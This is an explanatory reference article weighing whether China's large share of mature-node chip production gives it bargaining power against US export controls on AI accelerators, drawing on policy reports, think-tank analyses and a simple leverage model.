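# China's mature-node chip production as leverage against controls on AI chips

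## Mature-node chips, AI accelerators and the controls on them

Mature-node chips, also called legacy or foundational chips, are semiconductors made with older, well-established processes, usually of 28 nanometres or larger. Cars, factory machines, medical devices and weapons depend on them. China produced about a third of the world's supply in 2024, according to an estimate by the research firm TrendForce cited in *Section 301 and China* (2026), a US Congressional Research Service briefing.

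An AI accelerator is an advanced chip for training and running large AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known accelerators, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, fabricates them. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to accelerators, the memory they use and the equipment for making them. The question is whether China's hold on the supply of ordinary chips gives it enough bargaining power to weaken these restrictions.

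### Process nodes and the two stages of manufacture

A process node is a set of design rules and manufacturing techniques, named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). In early generations the length matched a physical feature of the transistor, the tiny switch that makes up a chip's circuits, but in recent ones it is little more than a label. A smaller number generally means newer technology, with more transistors in the same area and less energy per calculation. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200, the accelerator at the centre of recent US policy, on a 5-nanometre-generation process.

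Small transistors greatly improve AI accelerators but do little for many other chips. A chip that switches the current to an electric motor has to withstand voltages that would destroy very small transistors, and a temperature sensor needs few transistors. According to the Congressional Research Service, the node does not indicate performance for some types of chip. Makers of these parts often keep using old production lines, whose machines they paid off years ago.

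Chip manufacture begins with wafer fabrication, in which a factory builds circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch material away along the pattern and add atoms of other elements that change how the silicon conducts. They repeat the cycle dozens of times, often over two or three months, until the wafer carries hundreds or thousands of identical chips.

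Packaging and testing come next. Workers and machines cut up the wafer, connect each chip to metal contacts, seal it in a protective case and check that it works. This often happens in another country and sometimes under another owner, so the number of chips "made in China" depends on which stage is counted. According to the Congressional Research Service, design and fabrication account for 90% of the industry's value, so packaging adds relatively little. But carmakers need packaged chips, so a country that controls only the packaging stage can still cut off the supply of finished chips.

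### The main kinds of mature-node chip

A modern car contains all of the main kinds:

- Microcontrollers are small computers on a single chip, with their own processor and memory. One in the door raises the window and stops it when it meets a hand.
- Analog and power chips handle continuously varying voltages and currents instead of digital ones and zeros. One steps the 12-volt battery supply down to the few volts that the car's electronics can take.
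- Discretes are chips with a single function, such as a diode or a transistor. A diode on the power line absorbs voltage spikes that would otherwise damage the engine's control unit.
- Sensors turn a physical quantity into an electrical signal. An accelerometer registers the sudden deceleration of a crash, and the airbag fires on its signal.

Mature-node chips run phone screens, wireless links and industrial controls. Chips made of silicon carbide, which tolerates higher voltages and temperatures than plain silicon, are used in radar, avionics and missile guidance. AI servers also need mature-node chips to regulate the power that reaches their accelerators.

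Mature-node chips made up 88% of world chip sales by volume in 2023 and 40% by value, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those shares imply that the average mature-node chip sold for about one eleventh of the price of the average advanced chip. But a missing chip can cost its buyer far more than its price, because a carmaker that lacks a diode worth a few cents cannot finish the car.

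### A disputed boundary

There is no single definition of "mature". The Congressional Research Service uses the term for nodes of 22 or 28 nanometres and larger. The CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States, sets the threshold at 28 nanometres, and companies that take its money may not produce anything below that node in China for ten years. Commerce Department regulations add other tests, including wafer diameter (up to 8 inches for silicon) and the absence of 3D packaging, which stacks chips on top of one another. Wafer size is a useful test for diodes and power transistors, to which node numbers hardly apply.

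Chinese policy treats 28-nanometre technology and silicon carbide as advanced, and encourages foreign investment, acquisitions and technology transfer in both. The US government, by contrast, counts a new 28-nanometre plant in China as legacy capacity.

Estimates of China's market share depend on which nodes count as mature. The technical boundary between mature and advanced nodes is also blurred. The Congressional Research Service cites several experts who put the overlap in technology between one node and the next at up to 80%. A chipmaker that has mastered 28 nanometres has learned much of what it needs for the next node, and some of its machines can make both old and new chips.

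### How the controls developed, 2022 to 2025

The US government first targeted individual companies. It placed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design group, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. In 2020 it extended the controls to chips that factories anywhere make for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

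In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted the sale to China of the most powerful accelerators, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 BIS revised its limits, basing them on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, and the new limits covered both chips. Nvidia then released the H20, which has less processing power but fast memory.

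In 2024, BIS extended the controls further up the supply chain. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an accelerator, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, including "node-agnostic" tools that work for both mature and advanced chips. It also added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Mature-node technology in general remained available to China.

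The United States both tightened and loosened its controls on AI chips in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant to stop China from obtaining computing power through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also imposed a licence requirement on the H20, then in August approved the chip's sale on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds.

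### The controls in early December 2026

Exporters still need a licence to send China any accelerator more powerful than the H200, such as those in Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. High-bandwidth memory and the equipment for making advanced chips also remain controlled.

On 15 January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and weaker chips from the United States to buyers in China. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance below 21,000. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

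The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders and that its total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A 25% tariff applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

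Sales under this rule came late and soon stopped. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but in July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

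Beijing is part of the obstacle to H200 sales in China. It has restricted imports of the chips to reduce dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong in November because it had withheld approval for large-scale imports, AsiaOne reports.

The newest federal rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns third countries. Its main parts include a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, meaning that chips sold there may end up elsewhere, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce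 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Another part of the rule covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will be used at a data centre, wherever it is, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or across linked ones. An H200 scores about 15,800 by Nvidia's published specifications, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, a small number for an AI data centre. Operators that already provided such a service have 90 days to obtain a licence.

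The rule also makes it harder for foundries and packaging firms to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not an AI accelerator. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme, while tightening controls on the routes the administration considers most exposed.

The commercial effect came within about a week, when Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the halt was temporary.

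Congress may go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three, none of which is yet law:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
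- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department make exporters keep track of where their advanced AI chips are after they leave the United States, so that diverted ones come to light.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and would give partner governments 150 days to align their own rules.

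The controls have several aims, which sometimes conflict. The Congressional Research Service lists restricting China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, curbing the computing and AI applications that depend on them, and preserving the American lead. These aims reflect a concern that China's military will use commercial advances. BIS says the November rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS (2026) uses the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence"). Critics of the controls argue that selling more chips would keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers, and that refusing to sell speeds up the development of China's own industry. How much Washington would give up by relaxing a control depends partly on whether they are right.

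### What "offset" can mean

The claim that mature-node chips offset the AI chip controls can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support another.

China could use its mature-node industry to replace the computing power it loses under the controls, making chips that do the work of the accelerators it cannot buy. Advanced packaging can group several mature-node chips into one more capable unit, and the Congressional Research Service names this as a possible way round the controls. But older transistors take up more room and use more energy per calculation, so a system of equal computing power would be larger and consume more electricity. This approach also does not draw on other countries' dependence on Chinese chips, since withholding microcontrollers from a German carmaker would not give China more computing power for AI.

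Offset can also mean getting an existing control relaxed. Beijing would withhold mature-node chips, or threaten to, until Washington loosened a rule. Such exchanges have happened with other goods. In July 2025, BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, would be another example if mature-node supply had contributed to it.

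In the remaining sense, leverage deters new controls, meaning that Washington would hold back from a measure because it feared a cutoff. This is the hardest kind of leverage to establish because officials can have many reasons for not issuing a rule. New restrictions, such as the November rule, are evidence against complete deterrence, but they don't show whether Washington would have gone further without the threat.

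### A simple test of leverage

Leverage is the ability to win a concession by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. The following test is this reference's own simplification and does not come from the literature. Suppose that Beijing threatens to stop exporting mature-node chips unless Washington lifts a control. Let *d* be the buyers' loss for each day of the cutoff, *k* China's loss for each day, and *T* the number of days until buyers can switch to other suppliers. Let *W* be what Washington thinks the control is worth and *B* what Beijing thinks its removal is worth. The threat can work only if both of these hold:

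*d* × *T* > *W*

*k* × *T* < *B*

For a cutoff of mature-node chips to work as leverage, it must harm buyers more than Washington thinks its AI chip controls are worth, and harm China less than Beijing expects to gain.

In a hypothetical example, a cutoff of mature-node chips costs buyers $300 million a day and China $100 million a day. Washington values its control on AI chips at $50 billion, and Beijing values the control's removal at $30 billion. If buyers need 120 days to switch suppliers, they lose $36 billion, which is less than the control is worth to Washington, so Washington can wait out the cutoff. If they need 200 days, they lose $60 billion while China loses $20 billion, and the threat can work. If they need 320 days, they lose $96 billion, but China loses $32 billion, which is more than the control's removal is worth to it.

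Slow switching therefore helps China only up to a point. With these numbers, the threat can work when the switching time *T* is between about 167 days (*W* divided by *d*) and 300 days (*B* divided by *k*). If Washington valued the control at $100 billion instead, the lower limit would rise to 333 days, which is above the upper limit, so the threat could not work at any switching time.

The same inequalities apply to deterrence if *W* is the value of a control that Washington has not yet imposed and *B* is the value to Beijing of avoiding it. They do not apply to replacing computing power, which involves no threat.

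The arithmetic omits several things. Buyers hold stocks, so their losses start low and climb, and a constant *d* overstates the early pressure. Much of the loss may fall on European or Japanese companies, whose troubles Washington may weigh less heavily than those of American ones. China's losses may also continue after day *T*, since customers that have approved another supplier may not come back. The test assumes that neither side gives way early and that the United States does not retaliate.

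*W* and *B* are the hardest quantities to estimate, because neither government publishes its valuation. Beijing's handling of the H200 gives an ambiguous hint about *B*. Beijing is keeping 600,000 licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so it does not appear to value easier access to that chip highly. It may still place a high value on access to Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment, and its reluctance may be a bargaining position. The Congressional Research Service raised that last possibility in 2025, when Beijing voiced security concerns about the H20 soon after Washington had approved it.

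## The view that mature-node supply gives China leverage

Several Western analysts hold that China's large role in making mature-node chips gives it, or soon will give it, power over the countries that buy them. Campanella and Haigh (2025) cite an industry forecast that China will have almost 40% of world capacity for these chips by 2032, and conclude that it will control "a major strategic chokepoint". According to the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, Chris Miller, the author of the history *Chip War*, warns that China is quietly turning the market into a weapon while the West focuses on advanced AI. The Chinese scholar He Pengyu makes a related argument with a different aim.

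### How the argument runs

Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* (2024) sets out the reasoning behind this view as one of several theories of harm then circulating in Washington. A wafer of the most advanced chips can sell for $20,000 to $50,000, and a wafer of legacy chips for a few hundred dollars. According to the theory, private chipmakers therefore have little reason to invest in mature nodes, especially while state-backed Chinese competitors are already adding capacity, so production becomes concentrated in China.

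Buyers then lose their alternatives. They won't leave a Chinese supplier until there is capacity elsewhere, and chipmakers elsewhere won't build it until buyers commit. Some chips already have no alternative source. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* found that American chip suppliers had no other foundry available for 31% of the chips that PRC-based foundries made for them, although chips from PRC-based foundries were only 2.8% of those in the products surveyed.

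Even a small share matters if the missing part is essential, because a factory can finish only as many cars as its scarcest part allows. A carmaker with enough of a certain diode for 60,000 cars and enough of everything else for 100,000 can finish only 60,000.

Beijing could use the threat of such losses as leverage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* warns that Chinese firms could refuse to supply American buyers, raise prices steeply or make supply depend on diplomatic concessions.

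Beijing has already shown that it can target supply restrictions at particular countries. In August 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Rhodium Group found the following year that shipments to most countries were recovering, while those to the United States and the Netherlands were still at zero and those to Japan remained low. These three countries lead the controls on chip technology exports to China. The restrictions did not stop Washington from tightening its AI chip controls in October 2023.

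### He Pengyu's case for "traditional" chips

In January 2025 the *Beijing Cultural Review* published an essay by He Pengyu, a postdoctoral researcher at Peking University's School of Government, which appeared in English as *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.* He wrote it mainly for Chinese sceptics who see mature-node chips as backward and the rush to build them as wasteful. He argues that a chip's quality depends on its design, materials and packaging as well as its node, so makers can keep improving chips built on an old process. Cars, consumer electronics and machinery use about 70% of the world's chips, by his figure, and these large markets give producers constant practice.

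He Pengyu takes Japan as his model. In the 1960s and 1970s, American chipmakers concentrated on parts for mainframe computers and neglected the cheap chips used in pocket calculators. Japanese chipmakers made those chips, and their customers pressed them for lower prices, faster delivery and fewer defects. They also adopted CMOS, a low-power circuit technology that American chipmakers thought risky. When they moved into memory chips, they could sell better products for less, and by 1986 they dominated the market. He Pengyu attributes their later decline partly to pursuing advanced technology at the expense of ordinary demand, and partly to trade agreements in which the Japanese government accepted limits on its industry.

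According to He Pengyu, Chinese-owned companies made only 5% of the world's chips in 2020, so the United States could restrict advanced technology while American and allied companies kept selling traditional chips in China. Chinese firms then expanded to meet demand during the car chip shortage and kept expanding after it ended. China can now make at scale the traditional chips that its own industries need. He Pengyu considers this one of the main reasons China could respond so firmly to the American controls of December 2024. It banned exports of dual-use goods to US military users, and its industry associations told members to be careful about buying American chips.

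This self-sufficiency protects China against retaliation, a factor the simple test of leverage leaves out, but it does not make foreign buyers more dependent. The essay mentions using chips against other countries in only one sentence, where He Pengyu writes that since Washington has applied a "chokehold" to advanced chips, China could do the same with traditional ones. He does not name the chips, the target or the concession to ask for. Neither of his two recommendations involves withholding exports. He says China should put no limit on its expansion and should restrict American companies in the Chinese market if they support US restrictions.

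### Design or by-product

He Pengyu urges China to make market dominance a strategic objective, but he describes its growth in the market so far mostly as companies seizing an unexpected opening. The Jamestown Foundation's *Encircling the West*, an American analysis of his essay, attributes much more planning to Beijing. It treats the essay as a statement of the logic behind official policy, while conceding that He Pengyu is not prominent in chip policy circles. The Jamestown title alludes to Mao's principle of surrounding the cities from the countryside. The comparison has some basis in the essay, which refers to a "base" in traditional chips as a *genjudi*, the Communists' word for their rural strongholds.

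According to Jamestown, Chinese policymakers think that mature-node chips are indispensable, that they are hard to sanction because they are so widely used, and that undercutting Western producers will give Beijing leverage over the United States. Jamestown's evidence for the last point is mostly about prices. One Chinese company cut the price of a silicon carbide wafer to $500, compared with an international benchmark of $1,500, and the foundry Hua Hong increased its revenue by 18% in early 2025 while its profit fell by nearly 90%.

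These figures show that Chinese companies will accept thin margins, but they don't establish why. Companies competing in a crowded home market would do much the same. He Pengyu himself rejects the idea of a ruinous price war, pointing to rising profits and full factories in 2024. Jamestown also says that China may need "selective market denial". In the context of He's essay, this most naturally means keeping American companies out of the Chinese market, which is different from cutting off foreign carmakers.

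Chi Loong Chin, a doctoral student at King's College London, argues in *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (2025) that China still relies on the West for advanced chips, but Western manufacturers, especially in Europe, now rely on China for a vast range of older ones. He calls the result "structural leverage". His main evidence is the halt in exports from the chipmaker Nexperia's plant in Dongguan in autumn 2025, which soon left European factories short of parts. That plant packages and tests chips, and some of the wafers come from Hamburg. The episode is therefore better evidence that European manufacturers depend on China than that this dependence comes from China's long investment in mature-node manufacturing, as Chin argues.

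Chin writes that China's strength in mature-node chips is "a deliberate outcome" of that investment, not merely a by-product of industrial policy. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2024) disagreed. They thought US pressure had probably helped to create China's position, because controls on advanced equipment left Chinese companies to expand in mature nodes, where they still could. Both accounts may be partly right. Beijing certainly meant to build a chip industry, but it could have done so for self-sufficiency, without planning to threaten anyone's supply.

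If China's mature-node supply gives it leverage, Beijing could use that leverage even if it didn't build up production for that purpose. Its intentions matter more for predicting whether it would accept losses to do so.

### Weaponized interdependence

Much of this debate draws on the theory in *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). The paper argues that economic networks tend to grow lopsided. Newcomers connect to whichever member already has the most connections, and in time most traffic passes through a few hubs. Earlier scholars had often assumed that global trade spreads power around, because each country comes to need many others.

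Farrell and Newman's leading example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms used it in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions did in 2016. Each new member made it more useful to the rest and harder to leave. A government can use such a hub to monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions able to give the order. Exclusion can be severe, as it was when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

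China meets the conditions about control fairly well. The factories are on its territory, including those that foreign companies own, and it has a working system of export restrictions. It is harder to show that China is a hub. A company that buys a voltage regulator gains nothing from using the same supplier as everyone else, so buyers lack the incentive that drew banks to SWIFT. Farrell and Newman doubt that their theory covers commodities with many suppliers, and they name oil as a market with "no single point of control". Mature-node chips come from factories in Taiwan, Japan, Europe, the United States and elsewhere as well as China.

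The comparison with oil can also understate China's leverage. A refinery can often replace one country's crude with another's, but a carmaker cannot use whichever microcontroller is available. Mature-node chips range from specialised 28-nanometre microcontrollers to off-the-shelf 350-nanometre power components, and include thousands of parts that are not interchangeable. Some have a dozen makers and others only one. China may therefore control the supply of certain parts even if it does not control the market as a whole.

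This resembles an older idea, that a country is open to pressure if it relies on another for a good and has no substitute supplier. Farrell and Newman trace that idea to the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye and distinguish it from their own. Such dependence applies only to particular goods and buyers, and it lasts only until a substitute appears. It is a more modest basis for the view than a global chokepoint, but it fits mature-node chips better.

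China's leverage also depends on how easily buyers can replace each kind of chip, and Rhodium Group's analysis of this gives some reason to doubt the view. Microcontrollers are hard to replace because they run their maker's own software, so switching to a new one means reworking the product. Analog chips, power chips and discretes generally carry no such software, so changing supplier is in theory much easier. China has more capacity than any other country in these easier-to-replace chips, but in 2024 it depended largely on foreign suppliers for automotive microcontrollers.

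### Whether old nodes lead to new ones

He Pengyu's essay puts more weight on a separate claim, that a country learns to make advanced chips by making mature-node ones. "You have to start with the mature nodes," Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told Fortune. If so, mature-node production could help China replace the computing power it cannot buy.

Much of the work at mature nodes carries over to advanced ones, because factories at every node share many of the same steps and have to find the sources of defects. Expansion at mature nodes has also given China's equipment and materials companies customers they previously lacked. By 2023, the revenue of Naura, the largest Chinese maker of chip equipment, had reached nearly ten times its 2017 level, according to He Pengyu.

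The estimate of up to 80% overlap applies only to adjacent nodes, and an accelerator such as the H200 is several steps away from 28 nanometres. By a common count, there are five steps from 28 to 5 nanometres (28, 20, 16, 10, 7, 5). If each step kept 80% of the previous node's technology, the overlap between 28 and 5 nanometres would be about 33% (0.8⁵). This is only an illustration, since technology does not divide so neatly.

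The hardest part of making advanced chips, printing the finest circuits, does not carry over from mature-node production. Factories print mature-node circuits with deep ultraviolet light. The most advanced processors need extreme ultraviolet machines, whose much shorter wavelength draws finer lines, and export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, still reached 7 nanometres with the older machines. The usual method is to build up a fine pattern through several exposures, which raises costs and adds chances for error. Rhodium Group expected Chinese firms to use the older equipment for AI accelerators as well as phone processors.

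TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) finds a similar limit among toolmakers. Chinese firms are taking market share in cleaning, etching and deposition equipment, and the leading ones have early tools capable of 7-nanometre work. But they don't exchange results closely enough with chip factories to prove their tools at advanced nodes. He Pengyu credits mature-node growth with creating links between factories and suppliers, but those links evidently aren't yet close enough for this. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, and experience with microcontrollers does little to help firms make it.

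Mature-node experience therefore helps China make accelerators, though slowly, and less efficiently than foreign foundries with the newest machines. The more this experience helps, the less Beijing needs Washington to lift a control, and the smaller the loss it should be willing to bear to get one lifted. China must also be ready to stop selling mature-node chips if it wants to use them as leverage, but it has to sell them in large volumes to keep learning.

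### What the view requires

According to Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, a true chokepoint has three features: one country or a close alliance dominates supply, buyers cannot find substitutes in the short term, and a cutoff hurts the target far more than the country imposing it. By dominance he means close to 90% of the market, roughly China's share of rare-earth refining. China's share of mature-node supply is a third, well short of that. By this standard, mature-node supply gives China leverage only if its share is far higher in particular parts and those parts go into products that the US government cares about.

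Those parts must also be slow to replace. China supplied about three-quarters of America's imported medical masks when the pandemic began, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so Fishman does not count masks as a chokepoint. Chips are a better candidate. DIGITIMES reports that car chips often stay in production for 10 to 15 years and that buyers value designs with a proven record over newer ones.

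To use chips as leverage, Beijing would have to limit its own losses. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and their magnets in 2024, which is small compared with the harm Fishman thinks a cutoff could do to the American economy. According to He Pengyu, China is the world's second-largest exporter of chips, so a general ban on chip exports would cost it much more than a rare-earth cutoff. A ban that hurt only American buyers would cost less but be harder to carry out. Most chips reach the United States inside components assembled elsewhere, so Beijing would have to track its chips through factories in third countries.

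Beijing must also tie the threat to AI chip controls, and Washington must believe that a concession would secure its supply of mature-node chips. Beijing would find it hard to convince Washington of this, because China would still have its factories after the United States relaxed a control and could repeat the threat to win another concession.

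## The view that the leverage is overstated

Sceptics doubt that Beijing has much to withhold. They argue that Chinese factories make mature-node chips chiefly for Chinese customers, and that foreign buyers can turn to other makers. Two versions of this argument, both from 2024, deal with overcapacity. The fear is that China will build more factories than its own market needs and flood the world with cheap chips, which could deprive foreign buyers of their alternatives.

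### Chinese chips for Chinese customers

Arrian Ebrahimi's *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity* (2024), a memo for the French research institute Ifri, argues that China is separating from the world market for mature-node chips rather than flooding it. Ebrahimi uses SMIC's sales as a proxy for those of the whole Chinese industry. Customers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau provided 47% of SMIC's revenue in 2017 and 80% in 2023. Over the same period, North America's share fell from 40% to 16%, and the share from Europe and the rest of Asia fell from 13% to less than 4%.

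He then argues that Chinese demand will roughly keep pace with new capacity. Chinese makers of phones, cars and connected devices are growing, and Beijing wants them to buy domestic chips. Its Made in China 2025 industrial plan set a goal of 70% local content. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025), a technology trade group's submission to the US Trade Representative, describes the plan as aimed more at replacing imports than at dominating exports.

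Ebrahimi cites an unpublished industry study which found that plants in China would cover about 90% of Chinese demand by 2030, up from 37% in 2020, if companies built every factory they had announced, so China would still be short of chips overall. Bernstein Research estimated in May 2024 that China would meet its own need for mature logic chips sooner, in about four more years at 2023's rate of spending. If expansion continued after that, China would have to export the extra chips.

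The last step in Ebrahimi's argument, about investment, is the weakest. He calculates that 17 Chinese chipmakers spent 12% of their 2023 revenue on research but only 8% on plant and equipment, and infers that they prioritized catching up in technology over expansion. SIA (2025), the trade association of US chipmakers, puts the average capital spending of China's foundries at 112% of revenue, compared with 33% for foundries elsewhere. SIA's members compete with Chinese companies, and its sample differs from Ebrahimi's. But SIA also reports that China's mature-node capacity rose from 1.2 million to 3 million wafers a month between 2015 and 2023, which is hard to reconcile with low investment.

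World capacity rose from about 6 million to 8.5 million wafers a month, or roughly 4.4% a year, while world demand grew by 2.9% a year. Supply therefore outgrew demand, but by much less than SIA suggests when it treats China's growth as evidence of overcapacity. SIA compares world demand with China's capacity alone, which grew by 12.1% a year.

As Chinese manufacturers switch to domestic suppliers, Ebrahimi expects the main effect abroad to come from American and European chipmakers offering elsewhere the chips they can no longer sell in China. Ebrahimi thinks this may lower world prices. Lower prices could eventually weaken these companies, but in the short run the shift reduces Beijing's leverage, because foreign buyers can turn to those chips if China cuts off supply.

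### Chips that leave China inside other goods

A chip sold to a Chinese customer may still end up abroad. In *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*, a review of the debate published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Andreas Schumacher quotes the head of a European chipmaker, who says that about half of the products shipped to China return to Western buyers after processing. If the same were true of SMIC's sales in China, about 40% of its output would leave the country inside finished goods, on top of the 20% it sells to foreign customers. The 40% figure is only an illustration, because the executive was describing chips imported into China.

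The United States imports few bare chips, as CCIA points out, so a Chinese ban on exporting them would do little direct harm to American buyers. To cut off the chips inside phones or appliances, Beijing would have to withhold the products themselves, a far broader measure that would also do more harm to China. Ebrahimi's argument therefore holds in a narrower form, in which Americans may depend heavily on electronics made in China but Beijing can withhold only a small share of the chips separately from the products that contain them.

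Europe is more exposed. The European Union is the third-largest destination for China's mature-node chips, excluding Hong Kong and Singapore, which mostly re-export what they receive (Rühlig 2025, *China's legacy chip buildout*, Swedish Institute of International Affairs).

### Factory utilisation and the fear of a flood

In CSIS's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China* (April 2024), the consultant Paul Triolo reached a conclusion similar to Ebrahimi's. Part of his essay concerns utilisation, the share of a factory's capacity in use. Analysts often take low utilisation as a sign of excess supply. Ebrahimi does too, citing Rhodium Group data in which Chinese chipmakers had higher utilisation than the world average between 2020 and 2023, and concludes that they could not yet meet Chinese demand.

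Triolo trusts the measure less. Chipmaking machines need a lot of maintenance, so utilisation of 70% to 90% is normal, and the factories that reached 99% during the pandemic were running their machines too hard. Some spare capacity is also deliberate. Triolo says some people in the industry consider 15% to 20% ideal because it can make up for output lost to fires, earthquakes and breakdowns.

Triolo would worry if a factory ran at 99% or 100% for two or three years with no worldwide shortage to explain it, because its owner might then be preparing to dump chips abroad. Ebrahimi, however, takes a full factory as a sign of scarcity. Utilisation also doesn't show how badly a foreign customer would suffer if the factory stopped supplying it.

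Triolo's stronger reasons for doubting a flood of Chinese chips concern how the business works. Foundries hold most of China's mature-node capacity, and they make what their customers order, often under long contracts for one type of chip. China's solar industry, by contrast, aimed at export markets from the start. Cheaper chips also do little to increase demand, because a carmaker does not put more voltage regulators in a car when their price falls.

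Quality was another obstacle. According to the 2024 CSIS essay, chips from Chinese foundries were significantly less reliable than foreign ones for uses such as cars. Triolo expected NXP, Infineon, Renesas and Texas Instruments to remain dominant even in China's market for car chips.

Triolo describes two possible outcomes by 2030. Chinese carmakers could win customers abroad and show that Chinese chips save money, and foreign carmakers could then begin to buy them too. Alternatively, political tension could keep Chinese chips mostly inside Chinese products, while manufacturers elsewhere stay with their existing suppliers. Triolo thinks the second is more likely, and US policy encourages it. According to CCIA, China's leading chipmakers are on government lists that effectively rule them out as suppliers to major American customers.

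### Why a national share can mislead

The estimate that China makes a third of the world's mature-node chips combines products that cannot replace one another. Most foundries specialise, and Rühlig notes that they cannot easily switch from one chip to another even at the same node.

China's share also varies with the node and the method of counting. Triolo attributes about 27% of capacity at 28 to 65 nanometres to Chinese firms, and about 20% at 90 to 180 nanometres. Rühlig uses slightly different node ranges and counts every plant in China, whoever owns it. His figures for 2023, which come from Rhodium Group, exclude memory chips:

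| Location of plants | Share of capacity, 20–45 nm | Share of capacity, 50–180 nm |
|---|---|---|
| China | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| Taiwan | 36.0% | 13.6% |
| United States | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Japan | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| Southeast Asia | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| European Union | 5.8% | 16.5% |
| South Korea | 3.7% | 7.1% |

Taiwan's share is larger at the newer nodes, while Europe's and Japan's are larger at the older ones, so China faces different competitors in each range. About 70% of capacity in both ranges is outside China. Under the plans in Rühlig's data, China's share would rise by less than three percentage points in each range by 2028.

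Chips are not interchangeable, which both supports and weakens the sceptics' case. The trade group CCIA argued in its *Post-Hearing Comments* (2025) that any Chinese dominance would affect particular chips and industries, so trade measures should be narrow. It cited the US government's survey, in which chips from China made up only 1.3% of the total by value. But sceptics who argue that chips are too specialised for China to flood the market cannot also assume that buyers could easily replace Chinese ones.

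Skeptics can argue more convincingly that China is weakest in microcontrollers, the chips that are hardest to replace. Rühlig thinks Europe is unlikely to become dependent on Chinese microcontrollers soon, but he sees a high risk of dependence in power MOSFETs, transistors that switch high voltages quickly. These are fairly standardized, so Chinese companies can win customers from foreign ones. Customers should be able to leave Chinese suppliers just as easily if another maker has spare capacity.

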